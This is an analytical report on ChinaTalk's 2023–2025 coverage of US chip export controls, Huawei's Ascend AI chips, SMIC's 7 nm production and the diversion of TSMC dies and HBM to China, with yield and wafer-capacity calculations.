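# ChinaTalk on Huawei Ascend chips, SMIC capacity and GPU smuggling, 2023 to 2025

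## What ChinaTalk is and what the US chip controls restricted

ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Its founder and editor-in-chief, Jordan Schneider, previously worked for the research firm Rhodium Group and the hedge fund Bridgewater. Since October 2022, the United States has limited which AI chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. Much of ChinaTalk's work from 2023 to 2025 dealt with how well those limits held. It covered whether SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make advanced chips in volume, how many AI chips the telecoms company Huawei could build, and how many chips from the US company Nvidia reached China despite the rules.

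ChinaTalk released its first episodes in September 2017. The show was called ChinaEconTalk in its early years, when Schneider lived in Beijing, and DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, described the show's newsletter as weekly translations from the messaging app WeChat. Schneider went full time in 2023 and counted 80 episodes and 145 newsletters that year. By the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*, the newsletter had 65,000 subscribers and a typical episode drew 10,000 to 15,000 listens.

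ChinaTalk now calls itself a "hybrid think tank and media outlet" and employs a few analysts. Its past funders include Coefficient Giving, the think tank CSIS and Anthropic. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it has a stake in how much computing power they get. Schneider says ChinaTalk takes only unrestricted money, meaning a funder cannot tie a grant to a particular piece of work.

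Most of the chip coverage consists of interviews, published as audio and edited transcripts. After big news, Schneider records an "emergency pod". He recorded ten in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, mostly about export controls and tariffs. ChinaTalk's 2025 semiconductor listings also include an annotated translation of Huawei's founder on basic research, and written analysis such as a set of charts on Beijing's spending on chipmaking equipment. Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, also carries the podcast but "exercises no editorial control" over it, so a claim that appears in both places has been checked only once.

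### Who makes the claims

Most of the chip numbers in ChinaTalk come from guests, who often got them from somewhere else. The figure of 200,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025, for example, came from the US Commerce Department. Three guests repeated it on air, two in August and one in October, but neither they nor ChinaTalk had made their own count. The transcripts also need careful reading. The August one has "Tesla" testifying to the 200,000, where the speaker almost certainly said Kessler, the name of the Commerce official who runs export controls. ChinaTalk does publish some estimates of its own. In November 2026, Schneider estimated in *ChinaTalk* that chips rented through data centres abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power.

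Four guests matter most here. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, and Doug O'Laughlin, who wrote the chip newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, works with him there. Both appear often, and they co-wrote an article with Schneider in April 2025, so they are authors as well as guests. Lennart Heim studied AI computing power at the think tank RAND. Chris McGuire spent a decade as a civil servant at the State Department, served on President Biden's National Security Council as deputy senior director for technology and national security, and then moved to the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire knows the government's analysis firsthand, but he is also judging a policy he worked on.

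ChinaTalk has published conflicting views of Huawei. The blurb for Patel's April 2025 episode, *Breaking Huawei + Tariffs Done Right with SemiAnalysis and Asianometry* (Schneider, 2025), described Huawei as giving Nvidia "a run for their money". Six months later, ChinaTalk published McGuire's interview as *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, with the subtitle "Why Huawei Can't Catch Nvidia".

The range of views on policy looks narrower. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* of August 2025, about Nvidia's H20 chip, Schneider, rather than a guest, listed the arguments for selling to China, which were that sales would take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software. Heim called the earlier ban on the chip "a big success". The other guest, the historian Chris Miller, saw it as an open empirical question how dependent on US technology China would let itself become. The speakers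 also argued at length against the view of the writer Ben Thompson, who was not on the show, that access to Taiwanese-made chips makes a Chinese invasion of Taiwan less likely.

In ChinaTalk's December 2025 *EMERGENCY POD* on the more powerful H200, a guest called selling the chip "unbelievably shortsighted". During the episode, Schneider invited Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to come on the show and make his case. Huang instead argued for sales at length on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in an exchange that the economics writer Noah Smith scored as a debate. In both emergency episodes, then, listeners heard the case against the controls mainly from people who were arguing against it.

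### How an AI chip is made

Engineers at Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips with specialised software, much of it American, and send the design files to a contract chipmaker, because neither company manufactures its own leading chips at scale. Manufacturing has been a bigger problem for Huawei than design. McGuire says that in 2019 Huawei had, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, manufactured by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that since 2020, any chipmaker that uses US technology has needed a licence to produce chips for Huawei.

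Manufacturers print chips on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 30 centimetres across. A machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch the pattern and add new material, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength draws finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and China cannot buy them.

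A factory with only deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines can still make 7 nm chips (the number is now a generation label, not a measurement) by printing the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and adds a risk of misalignment. US controls cover extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the more capable DUV machines, and much of the etching and deposition equipment used with them.

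A saw then cuts the wafer into separate pieces of silicon called dies. The yield is the share of dies good enough to sell. None of the main US rules targets the sawing.

The last big step is packaging, which places one or more dies on a common base next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is made of memory dies wired together vertically, so that data reaches the processor very fast. Huawei's current main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies of the older 910B this way. When Heim described the market in 2025, the world's three leading HBM makers were SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The control on this step dates from December 2024, and CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* names Huawei's Ascend line and SMIC as its key targets.

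Packaging has a yield of its own, and a failure at this stage throws away good dies along with the memory. The losses multiply. So a chipmaker's AI output depends on this product:

finished AI chips = wafers × share of wafers given to AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

McGuire tried two sets of guesses for China. In the first, the die yield is 30 percent, the packaging yield is 75 percent, and half the advanced wafers go to AI chips, with the rest going to phones. About 11 percent of the theoretical maximum then becomes finished AI chips. In the second, those three figures are 10, 50 and 25 percent, and the result is a little over 1 percent. The two results differ ninefold and no outsider knows the true values, which is a large part of why published estimates of Huawei's output differ so much.

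### Why the amount of computing power matters

Training a large model means running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, after each batch. A training run takes a roughly fixed number of operations, and developers want to finish it in weeks or months. A US rule of January 2025, never enforced, would have controlled the export of a model's weights once its training reached 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second but in practice sustains perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, which is 96 days on 30,000 chips or more than nine months on 10,000.

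The computing power used for a leading training run has also grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At that rate, a stock of chips that was just enough for a leading run two years ago would cover about an eighteenth of one today.

Serving a model, or inference, means answering users with weights that no longer change. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can write. If the weights fill 80 gigabytes, a chip that reads four terabytes a second can go through them 50 times a second, however fast its arithmetic. Operators handle many users in each pass, but more users and longer answers still require more chips.

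The H20 is poor for training but very good for serving. Heim rates its arithmetic performance at about a seventh of an H100's, but it reads memory at four terabytes a second, faster than both the H100 and the 910C (3.2 terabytes a second). Training and serving have also become harder to separate, because newer models "think" by producing long runs of tokens before they answer, and developers use such output to train the next model. Heim thinks this has made the H20 more valuable since its release.

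A country can make up for weak chips with more of them, but only up to a point. McGuire multiplies quality by quantity, and he says the government's analysts assumed that Chinese engineers could link any number of chips without losing performance. That assumption overstates China's capability. Heim mentions chips that overheat and software that lags behind Nvidia's, problems that don't appear in a specification sheet.

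Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Seven H20s make roughly one H100e, though this conversion ignores the H20's fast memory. The total also depends on whether the analyst uses advertised or measured speed. Huawei's specifications put the 910C fairly close to an H100, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek put its performance in use at 60 percent of an H100's. A stock of 100,000 910Cs is therefore 60,000 H100e by the researchers' figure and a good deal more by Huawei's specifications.

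### The rules by date

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that US companies need a licence to ship to.

- May 2019: BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List. The rule on chips that foreign factories make for Huawei follows a year later.
- December 2020: BIS adds SMIC, a date given in the journal appendix *US Restrictions Timeline*. According to CSIS, the two listings were meant to keep Huawei and SMIC from making chips more advanced than 10 nm, a line that SMIC had crossed by the time Huawei's Mate 60 phone appeared in 2023.
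- October 2022: BIS bans sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 of 2020 or better, and restricts the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which exchange data with neighbouring chips more slowly and so stay legal.
- October 2023: BIS closes that gap by counting a chip's total processing performance and how densely the chip packs it. Nvidia responds with the H20, weak in arithmetic and strong in memory, which the new thresholds did not limit.
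- December 2024: BIS bars advanced HBM from the whole of China, adds packaging equipment and more DUV technology to the controls, and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- April 2025: the government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence for the H20, as Caixin Global (2025) records. It does so by letter, which is quicker than writing a rule.
- July and August 2025: the Trump administration reverses course and lets H20 sales resume, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.
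- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China for a 25 percent fee. CRS's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the BIS rule that followed on 15 January 2026, under which an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Few had arrived by July 2026, when the head of BIS spoke of "minimal exports", as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

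As of December 2026, BIS still decides case by case whether to allow exports of H200-class chips to China. It approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips there between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), though Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Another rule from BIS (2026) has been in force since 19 November and requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

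## The Mate 60 Pro and SMIC's 7 nm chips, September 2023

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary responsible for the chip controls, was visiting China. The phone had 5G, whereas Huawei's flagships had offered only 4G since the company lost access to TSMC. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, had designed its processor, the Kirin 9000S, but it was unclear who had manufactured it.

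TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to work out how they were made, opened the phone and found features on the processor die that suggested SMIC had made it. The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2 percent more than the earlier Kirin 9000's, which TSMC had made on a 5 nm process. The engineers measured the spacing of the transistor gates, of the fins (the upright slivers of silicon that carry the current) and of the lowest metal wires. All three spacings were smaller than on SMIC's 14 nm process and larger than on a 5 nm one, so they concluded that the chip was made on a 7 nm process. SMIC calls this process N+2.

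Before the Mate 60 Pro, SMIC had already made a 7 nm chip for bitcoin mining, using a process called N+1, and was selling it by July 2022. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* points out that a mining chip is much easier to make than a phone processor, partly because it has no dense on-chip memory. A phone processor needs that memory, as well as a modem, graphics and image processing on the same die.

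In *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, written for TechInsights, James noted that TSMC and Intel had both made 7 nm chips without EUV machines. SMIC was repeating what TSMC had done about five years earlier.

### ChinaTalk's two pieces

In *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023), a ChinaTalk essay published on 12 September, Schneider asked what yield SMIC was getting, whether it could use the same methods to make AI chips that mattered, and whether Washington would now tighten export controls. Patel and O'Laughlin discussed the same questions in an emergency episode, *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (Zhang and Schneider, 2023), published on 18 September.

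*China AI & Semiconductors Rise: US Sanctions Have Failed* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), a long article, appeared on the same day as Schneider's essay. Schneider collaborated on the article and quotes its main forecast in his essay. All three pieces make the same argument.

Schneider was the most cautious of the group. He guessed that the yield was "not a complete joke", because a serious company would lose more than it gained by rushing out a phone that it could only sell by the thousand at a huge loss. He also allowed that Huawei might have hurried the launch to persuade Beijing, which was setting up a $40 billion chip fund, to keep paying for leading-edge chipmaking.

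### Tools that were still on sale

According to O'Laughlin, SMIC could equip a 7 nm factory while on the Entity List because most chipmaking machines aren't specific to one generation of chips. A machine that deposits metal for a 28 nm chip can usually do it for a 7 nm chip, since the lithography sets how fine the pattern is. CSIS's industry sources said a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment between neighbouring generations. Yet under the December 2020 licensing policy for SMIC, officials were to presume denial only for items "uniquely required" for 10 nm and below. Almost nothing is uniquely required, as suppliers truthfully stated in their licence applications.

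The lithography rules had the same gap. According to Patel and his co-authors, SMIC could still import ASML's 1980i, a DUV machine, and get it serviced. TSMC had used the same model to reach more than 100,000 7 nm wafers a month. War on the Rocks noted that China's access to DUV machines did not violate US rules, and that the Dutch restrictions would not take effect until January 2024.

Patel went further on the podcast, saying BIS handed out licences "like candy". The record is more mixed. Between November 2020 and April 2021, officials approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers. After August 2021, according to CSIS's sources, officials refused nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced sites. *Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller, 2023) cites a source close to the American equipment makers who said BIS was approving licences widely after October 2022. Both accounts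 could be true if SMIC ordered machines for its older factories and then moved them, as Patel and his co-authors alleged.

Fuller's claim that the Mate 60 Pro's chip was a direct result of this loose licensing seems too strong. SMIC had been working on N+2 since early 2020, and CSIS thought that by 2021 SMIC lacked experience more than equipment. Fuller also describes a surge of tool purchases in the third quarter of 2023. Those tools arrived too late to make the chips in a phone that went on sale in August, though they could make many later ones.

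On the podcast, Schneider compared the supply chain to a Jenga tower and said that if the foreign pieces were removed, China would not find replacements, however much it spent. Patel compared it to a jigsaw instead. He said that if the United States withholds one piece, Chinese engineers can study the gap and make a piece that fits, but if it withholds a hundred pieces out of two hundred, they can't. There is good evidence for his claim about withholding many pieces. CSIS's experts doubted that all of China's equipment makers together could supply even a tenth of the types of advanced machine that a 7 nm factory needs. His claim about a single piece fits the case less well, because SMIC never made the missing piece, EUV, which a 7 nm factory can do without.

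### Three signs of good yield

Some commentators said only 10 percent of SMIC's dies worked. Patel thought this was nonsense and gave three indirect reasons.

According to a leak, SMIC's defect density was about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. That is twice TSMC's level on its mature processes, but it would be very respectable for a new process. Patel himself called the figure hearsay.

Patel also saw straight fins and straight metal lines in the TechInsights cross-sections, where a bad process often leaves wavy ones. He admitted that this was a qualitative judgement. The evidence is also limited because TechInsights could only cut open a chip that had passed Huawei's tests, while yield depends on the dies that failed, which never left the factory.

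The remaining evidence on yield came from benchmark scores that people posted for their phones. Many chips work but run too slowly or use too much power, so the manufacturer sorts them and sets a cut-off. A company with poor yield tends to lower the cut-off, so its phones vary more in performance. Phones with one Qualcomm chip, made on a troubled Samsung process, had differed by as much as 10 percent. The Mate 60 Pros seemed to differ very little, although Patel wanted much more testing. But Huawei could have got the same result by keeping the cut-off high and discarding many slow chips, which a state-backed company with a point to prove might well do.

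Others interpreted the phone differently. *Have US sanctions failed to hurt China's chip production?* (Tsui, 2023) quoted consultants who thought the benchmarks were a poor guide to real use. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* said the yield could be as low as 15 percent.

Raimondo gave the government's view on 19 September at a hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (transcript published as *Chips on the Table*, 2024). She told Representative Darrell Issa that the phone had upset her and that the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale". She didn't say how many chips would count as scale, and the controls in question were her own department's. Still, her statement is compatible with Patel's, because scale depends on wafer capacity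 as well as yield, and Patel's own article forecast that SMIC's first 7 nm factory would not have all its lithography machines until mid-2024.

Huawei's sales plans are better evidence than any of Patel's three signs. According to CSIS, the company expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chip. A wafer has room for about 600 dies of that size. At a yield of 10 percent, 20 million chips would take some 335,000 wafers, or eleven months' output from a factory making 30,000 wafers a month. At 80 percent, they would take about 42,000. Huawei may not have sold as many phones as it planned, but it would hardly have made this plan if nine in ten dies were defective.

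### From a phone chip to an AI chip

Schneider wrote that a leading AI chip differs "in degree, not in kind" from what Huawei and SMIC had just made. A standard formula shows how large that difference of degree is. Suppose defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, and that a single one ruins a die. A die with area A then catches A × D defects on average, and the chance that it catches none is

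Y = exp(−A × D)

The Kirin 9000S has an area of 1.07 square centimetres. The main die of Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, measures 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres according to Tom's Hardware, or 6.66 square centimetres. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody outside SMIC knew the true defect density.

| Defects per cm² | Phone chip (1.07 cm²) | AI die (6.66 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (half the leaked figure, about TSMC's level) | 93% | 63% |
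| 0.10 | 90% | 51% |
| 0.14 (the leaked figure for SMIC) | 86% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 81% | 26% |

Moving from the bottom row to 0.10 barely changes the phone business but doubles the output of AI dies. At 0.20, one wafer yields roughly 480 good phone chips or 21 good AI dies, so each good AI die takes about 23 times as much silicon as a good phone chip, although it is only six times as large.

The dispute about the yield of the phone's chip therefore mattered far more for AI chips than for phones. If the 15 percent figure had been right, the formula would imply about 1.8 defects per square centimetre, and at that density fewer than one AI die in 100,000 would work.

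Real factories get somewhat better yields on large dies than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster and a designer can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noticed that the 910B has fewer AI cores than its predecessor and suggested low yield as one possible reason. However, the formula leaves out chips that work but run too slowly.

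So Schneider was right about the process, because the same machines and steps make both chips. But the phrase was a misleading guide to how many AI chips China could produce, and it left out the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that AI chips need and phone chips don't. Huawei's later designs suggest that die size did become a problem. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950 of 2026 uses two dies of about 4 square centimetres each, down from 6.65 in the 910C, probably to improve the yield.

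### The two-year forecast

In a passage that Schneider quoted, Patel predicted that Huawei, Biren, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and MetaX would "easily" deliver A100-class chips on SMIC's 7 nm process within two years, "at significant volumes". The A100 was a sensible target, since TSMC had made it on a 7 nm process too. But Patel's article gives no figure for "significant volumes", so the forecast is hard to score.

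Patel and his co-authors estimated the capacity of SMIC's first 7 nm factory, which they had heard would have 15 advanced DUV machines. They assumed that each machine could expose 165 wafer layers an hour and that every wafer needs 60 layers. That comes to about 41 wafers an hour, or 30,000 a month, if no machine ever stops. They thought these assumptions were conservative, because only about 40 of the layers are critical and older machines could print some of the rest. They said 30,000 wafers a month would produce more than ten million dies a year of the kind in Nvidia's H100, "even with 50% yields". But the leaked defect density they cite implies a yield of 39 percent for the 910B's die, and the H100's die is larger, so its yield would be lower.

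Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, by SemiAnalysis's later count, but it used dies from TSMC as well while SMIC struggled to get production going. The article also forecast a true 5 nm chip from SMIC in 2025 or 2026, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a SemiAnalysis teardown of SMIC's next process, reported 113 million and classed the process as third-generation 7 nm. The 5 nm forecast had assumed unchanged restrictions, though, and BIS tightened them the month after the article appeared.

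### What a blockade would gain and cost

Schneider thought the Biden administration had set its limit at 14 nm for reasons that no longer held. It had feared that allies would reject anything stricter, but they proved more willing than expected. During the chip shortage it had welcomed Chinese spending on older types of chips, but it now saw that spending as a threat. And it had probably assumed that nobody could use DUV to make competitive AI chips in volume.

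The alternative was to cut China off from the whole toolchain. According to Patel's article, this would cover immersion DUV machines, light-sensitive coatings, masks, etching and deposition equipment, measuring equipment, and the servicing of machines already in China. Schneider considered servicing the most important, because without it the installed machines would "brick out" and Chinese companies would have to re-engineer much of the supply chain themselves. He expected this to put China a decade or more behind the leading edge, perhaps permanently.

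Schneider weighed that against the revenue that American toolmakers would lose, and with it some of their research budgets. He also expected China to retaliate against companies such as Apple and Tesla. Some foreign suppliers would remove American technology from their products to keep selling to China, and progress in consumer electronics would slow. The United States would also have to stop claiming that it was not trying to contain China, though he thought Beijing had stopped believing this long before.

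Schneider put no figures on these costs. The gain is also uncertain, because ASML and Tokyo Electron answer to the Dutch and Japanese governments. He expected a blockade to upset allies only "moderately".

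## Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C: who made them, how many and how good

Washington tightened its controls in steps rather than imposing the blockade that Schneider had weighed in 2023. Two ChinaTalk interviews in 2025 seemed to disagree about whether those steps had worked. In April, in *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Patel said that Huawei had built a strong system out of weak chips and would keep raising its output unless Washington closed the loopholes. In October, McGuire said that the controls were working and that Huawei could not realistically catch up with Nvidia.

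Patel and McGuire disagreed less than it seems, because Patel was talking mostly about how good Huawei's engineering was and McGuire about how much Huawei could make. By September 2025 Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, had also concluded that the controls were holding back Chinese chip production, two years after Patel co-wrote the article headlined "US Sanctions Have Failed".

### CloudMatrix

Patel's main example was CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks by optical fibre. He compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips. He said Huawei's system used about 550 kilowatts, compared with 140 for Nvidia's, and delivered two to three times the performance. He thought China could supply the electricity because it builds power infrastructure more readily than the United States does.

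The technology writer Liao gives fuller specifications in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*. A petaflop here is 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Arithmetic (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
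| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

Patel's "two to three times" is about right for memory speed but too high for arithmetic. By his own figures, Huawei used almost four times as much power as Nvidia, not the two to three times he stated. Nvidia's rack does 2.3 times as much arithmetic per kilowatt as Huawei's.

### TSMC's dies and SMIC's

Patel said that TSMC had made most of the dies in these systems, despite the 2020 restrictions on supplying Huawei. In October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei accelerator and found a TSMC-made 910B inside.

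Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered a chip from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B, according to two people cited by The Japan Times (2025). To get its dies made, Huawei needed only a go-between that TSMC was still allowed to serve. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the teardown and could face a fine of $1 billion or more from a US investigation, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

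heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that TSMC denied supplying Huawei after September 2020, and that Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market. Huawei's denial is hard to believe, because CSET found the chip on Huawei's cloud service and named Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek as buyers. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC.

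The evidence that SMIC made 910Bs too is less direct. CSET treats the chip as Chinese-made, but says only that it "is believed to be" a product of SMIC's N+2 process. CSET thought the 910B had fewer active cores (20 to 25, down from 30 to 32) either because SMIC's yield was low or because Huawei had made the die smaller to fit more on each wafer. The die photographs described in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* are evidence against both explanations. They show only about 25 cores in total, so few can be switched off, and the die grew from 456 to 666 square millimetres. Tom's Hardware took the larger size as a sign of SMIC's less dense process, but Huawei had also enlarged the chip's biggest on-chip memory sixfold, which takes up space whoever makes the die.

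Teardowns are better evidence, but they cover few chips. TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), but other units could still contain SMIC dies.

By a rough count, Huawei may have needed few dies from SMIC. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascends for 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Together, these chips contain about two million dies. If a quarter of the packages failed, Huawei would have used about 2.6 million dies, still fewer than it got from TSMC. SemiAnalysis does think SMIC was making Ascend dies in quantity by 2025, but many had no memory to go with them. McGuire has suggested that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. In the interview he said this would be bad news about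 enforcement and good news about SMIC's capacity.

### What became of the 2023 forecast

Patel forecast A100-class chips from Huawei and five other companies within two years, by September 2025. Huawei had nearly met the forecast on performance before he made it. CSET found the 910B in technical documents from October 2022, rated at up to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 312 trillion for the A100. Huawei's volumes in 2025 were significant by every published estimate.

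There is no proof that SMIC made those volumes, which was the part of the forecast that mattered for export controls. SMIC probably reached them in 2026, with the Ascend 950. In its notes for the 2023 episode, ChinaTalk had promised only A100-class chips "coming out of China". That looser claim has held up better, though a chip with Taiwanese dies and Korean memory doesn't fit it neatly. The rest of Patel's list did worse. In the October 2025 interview, Schneider said the other Chinese designers could be rounded down to zero. That was harsh on Cambricon, whose chips SemiAnalysis describes as popular with ByteDance, but Cambricon wasn't on Patel's list.

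### How many chips Huawei made in 2025

| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts | Dies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | AI chips | 400,000 if all were 910Cs |
| Bloomberg, as McGuire read it | about 300,000 | finished 910Cs | 600,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | finished Ascends of both kinds | 1.46 million |

Bloomberg had reported that Huawei would double its 910C output to 600,000 in 2026, so McGuire inferred an output of 300,000 for 2025. The same reporting, relayed in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, put 2026 output at up to 1.6 million dies. Counting those dies as chips would more than double the estimate of Huawei's planned output.

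Commerce and SemiAnalysis both appear to count finished chips, so confusion between dies and chips doesn't explain the gap between their figures. The TSMC dies might explain part of it, if Commerce was counting only what Huawei could make from Chinese silicon. McGuire trusted the official number, arguing that the government probably had good reason to publish it, and said Bloomberg's report put Huawei "in the same ballpark". SemiAnalysis said 200,000 was significantly off. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, but it takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so its estimate is only partly independent.

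In an article that December, McGuire tested 800,000 chips as a deliberately extreme case, "double the highest public estimates", although SemiAnalysis had published its figure of 805,000 three months earlier. He said SemiAnalysis had estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which is close to its forecast for 2026. The error does little harm to his argument, because he calculated that even with 800,000 chips, Huawei would have produced about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025.

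### Memory as the limit

SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have made far more than 805,000 chips in 2025 with enough memory. A 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and China had acquired about 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them. Seven million arrived in the month between BIS's announcement of the HBM control in December 2024 and the compliance date.

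Some memory still reached China after that, because the control covered loose stacks but not every chip that contained them. In the scheme Patel described, the Taiwanese chip-design company Faraday had stacks packaged beside a cheap processor die with weak, low-temperature solder. Buyers in China could melt the solder, remove the memory and reuse it. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis believed it had ended the scheme by exposing it.

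SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It wrote that at most 20,000 of those wafers would yield "millions of Ascend die per month". That can't be right, because a wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910B's size, so 20,000 wafers could hold at most about 1.6 million. At the 39 percent yield that the leaked defect density implies, 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 7.5 million working dies a year. Pairing those dies in 910Cs would require about 30 million stacks of memory.

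That capacity depended on foreign tools, as Patel had complained in April. He thought the government should have restricted chipmaking equipment before restricting Nvidia's H20. A later case supports his suspicion that tools were getting through. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, paid a penalty of over $252 million for 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Most of Patel's complaints, however, were about what the rules allowed.

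China's own memory makers couldn't fill the gap quickly. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, the largest of them, to make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis therefore predicted that Huawei's output would fall that year.

### McGuire's wafer calculation

McGuire made his case in October with a sum about 2027. He expected Nvidia to make seven to eight million chips that year, and its best chip to be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. To match Nvidia, Huawei would need about 200 million chips. With the more generous of his two guesses at SMIC's yields, that takes:

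200 million ÷ 0.75 ÷ 0.30 ÷ 80 dies per wafer ≈ 11 million wafers

McGuire gave the same answer and compared it with TSMC's total output of 17 million wafers a year. His figure holds only if each chip has one die of the 910B's size and every wafer goes to AI chips. A 910C has two dies, which doubles the figure to 22 million wafers. Giving half the wafers to phones, as McGuire's guess also assumed, would double it again, to 44 million. Huawei's newer design, with two smaller dies, would need roughly 12 million if no wafers went to phones.

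None of these versions is within SMIC's reach. At 80,000 a month, it would make just under a million wafers a year. Schneider asked whether Huawei needs to match Nvidia at all, since Nvidia supplies the world and Huawei mainly China. McGuire conceded that Huawei might be able to support one competitive AI company if China concentrated its chips there. That would take far fewer than 200 million chips, and his calculation doesn't show that Huawei would fall short.

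### Whole systems against single chips

Jensen Huang argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that China could use four or ten times as many chips, because AI work can be split up and Chinese energy is practically free. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* answered with two imaginary countries with equal computing power on paper. One has 1.55 million chips, many of them powerful, and the other has about seven million, mostly weak ones. The article argues that the second country can't train a leading model because its chips must constantly exchange data over links much slower than their own memory. In training, the chips also have to combine their updates in step, so slow links leave them idle.

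Liao replied that this describes a collection of separate chips, whereas Huawei designs CloudMatrix's processors, links and software together. Liao also argued that an inefficient system Chinese companies can buy is more useful to them than a better one they can't. Epoch AI's analysis supports Liao on CloudMatrix, where all 384 chips can communicate at full speed at once, although each link has less than half the capacity of Nvidia's. Epoch AI is more doubtful about Huawei's planned system of 8,192 chips, in which distant chips would share links that can become congested.

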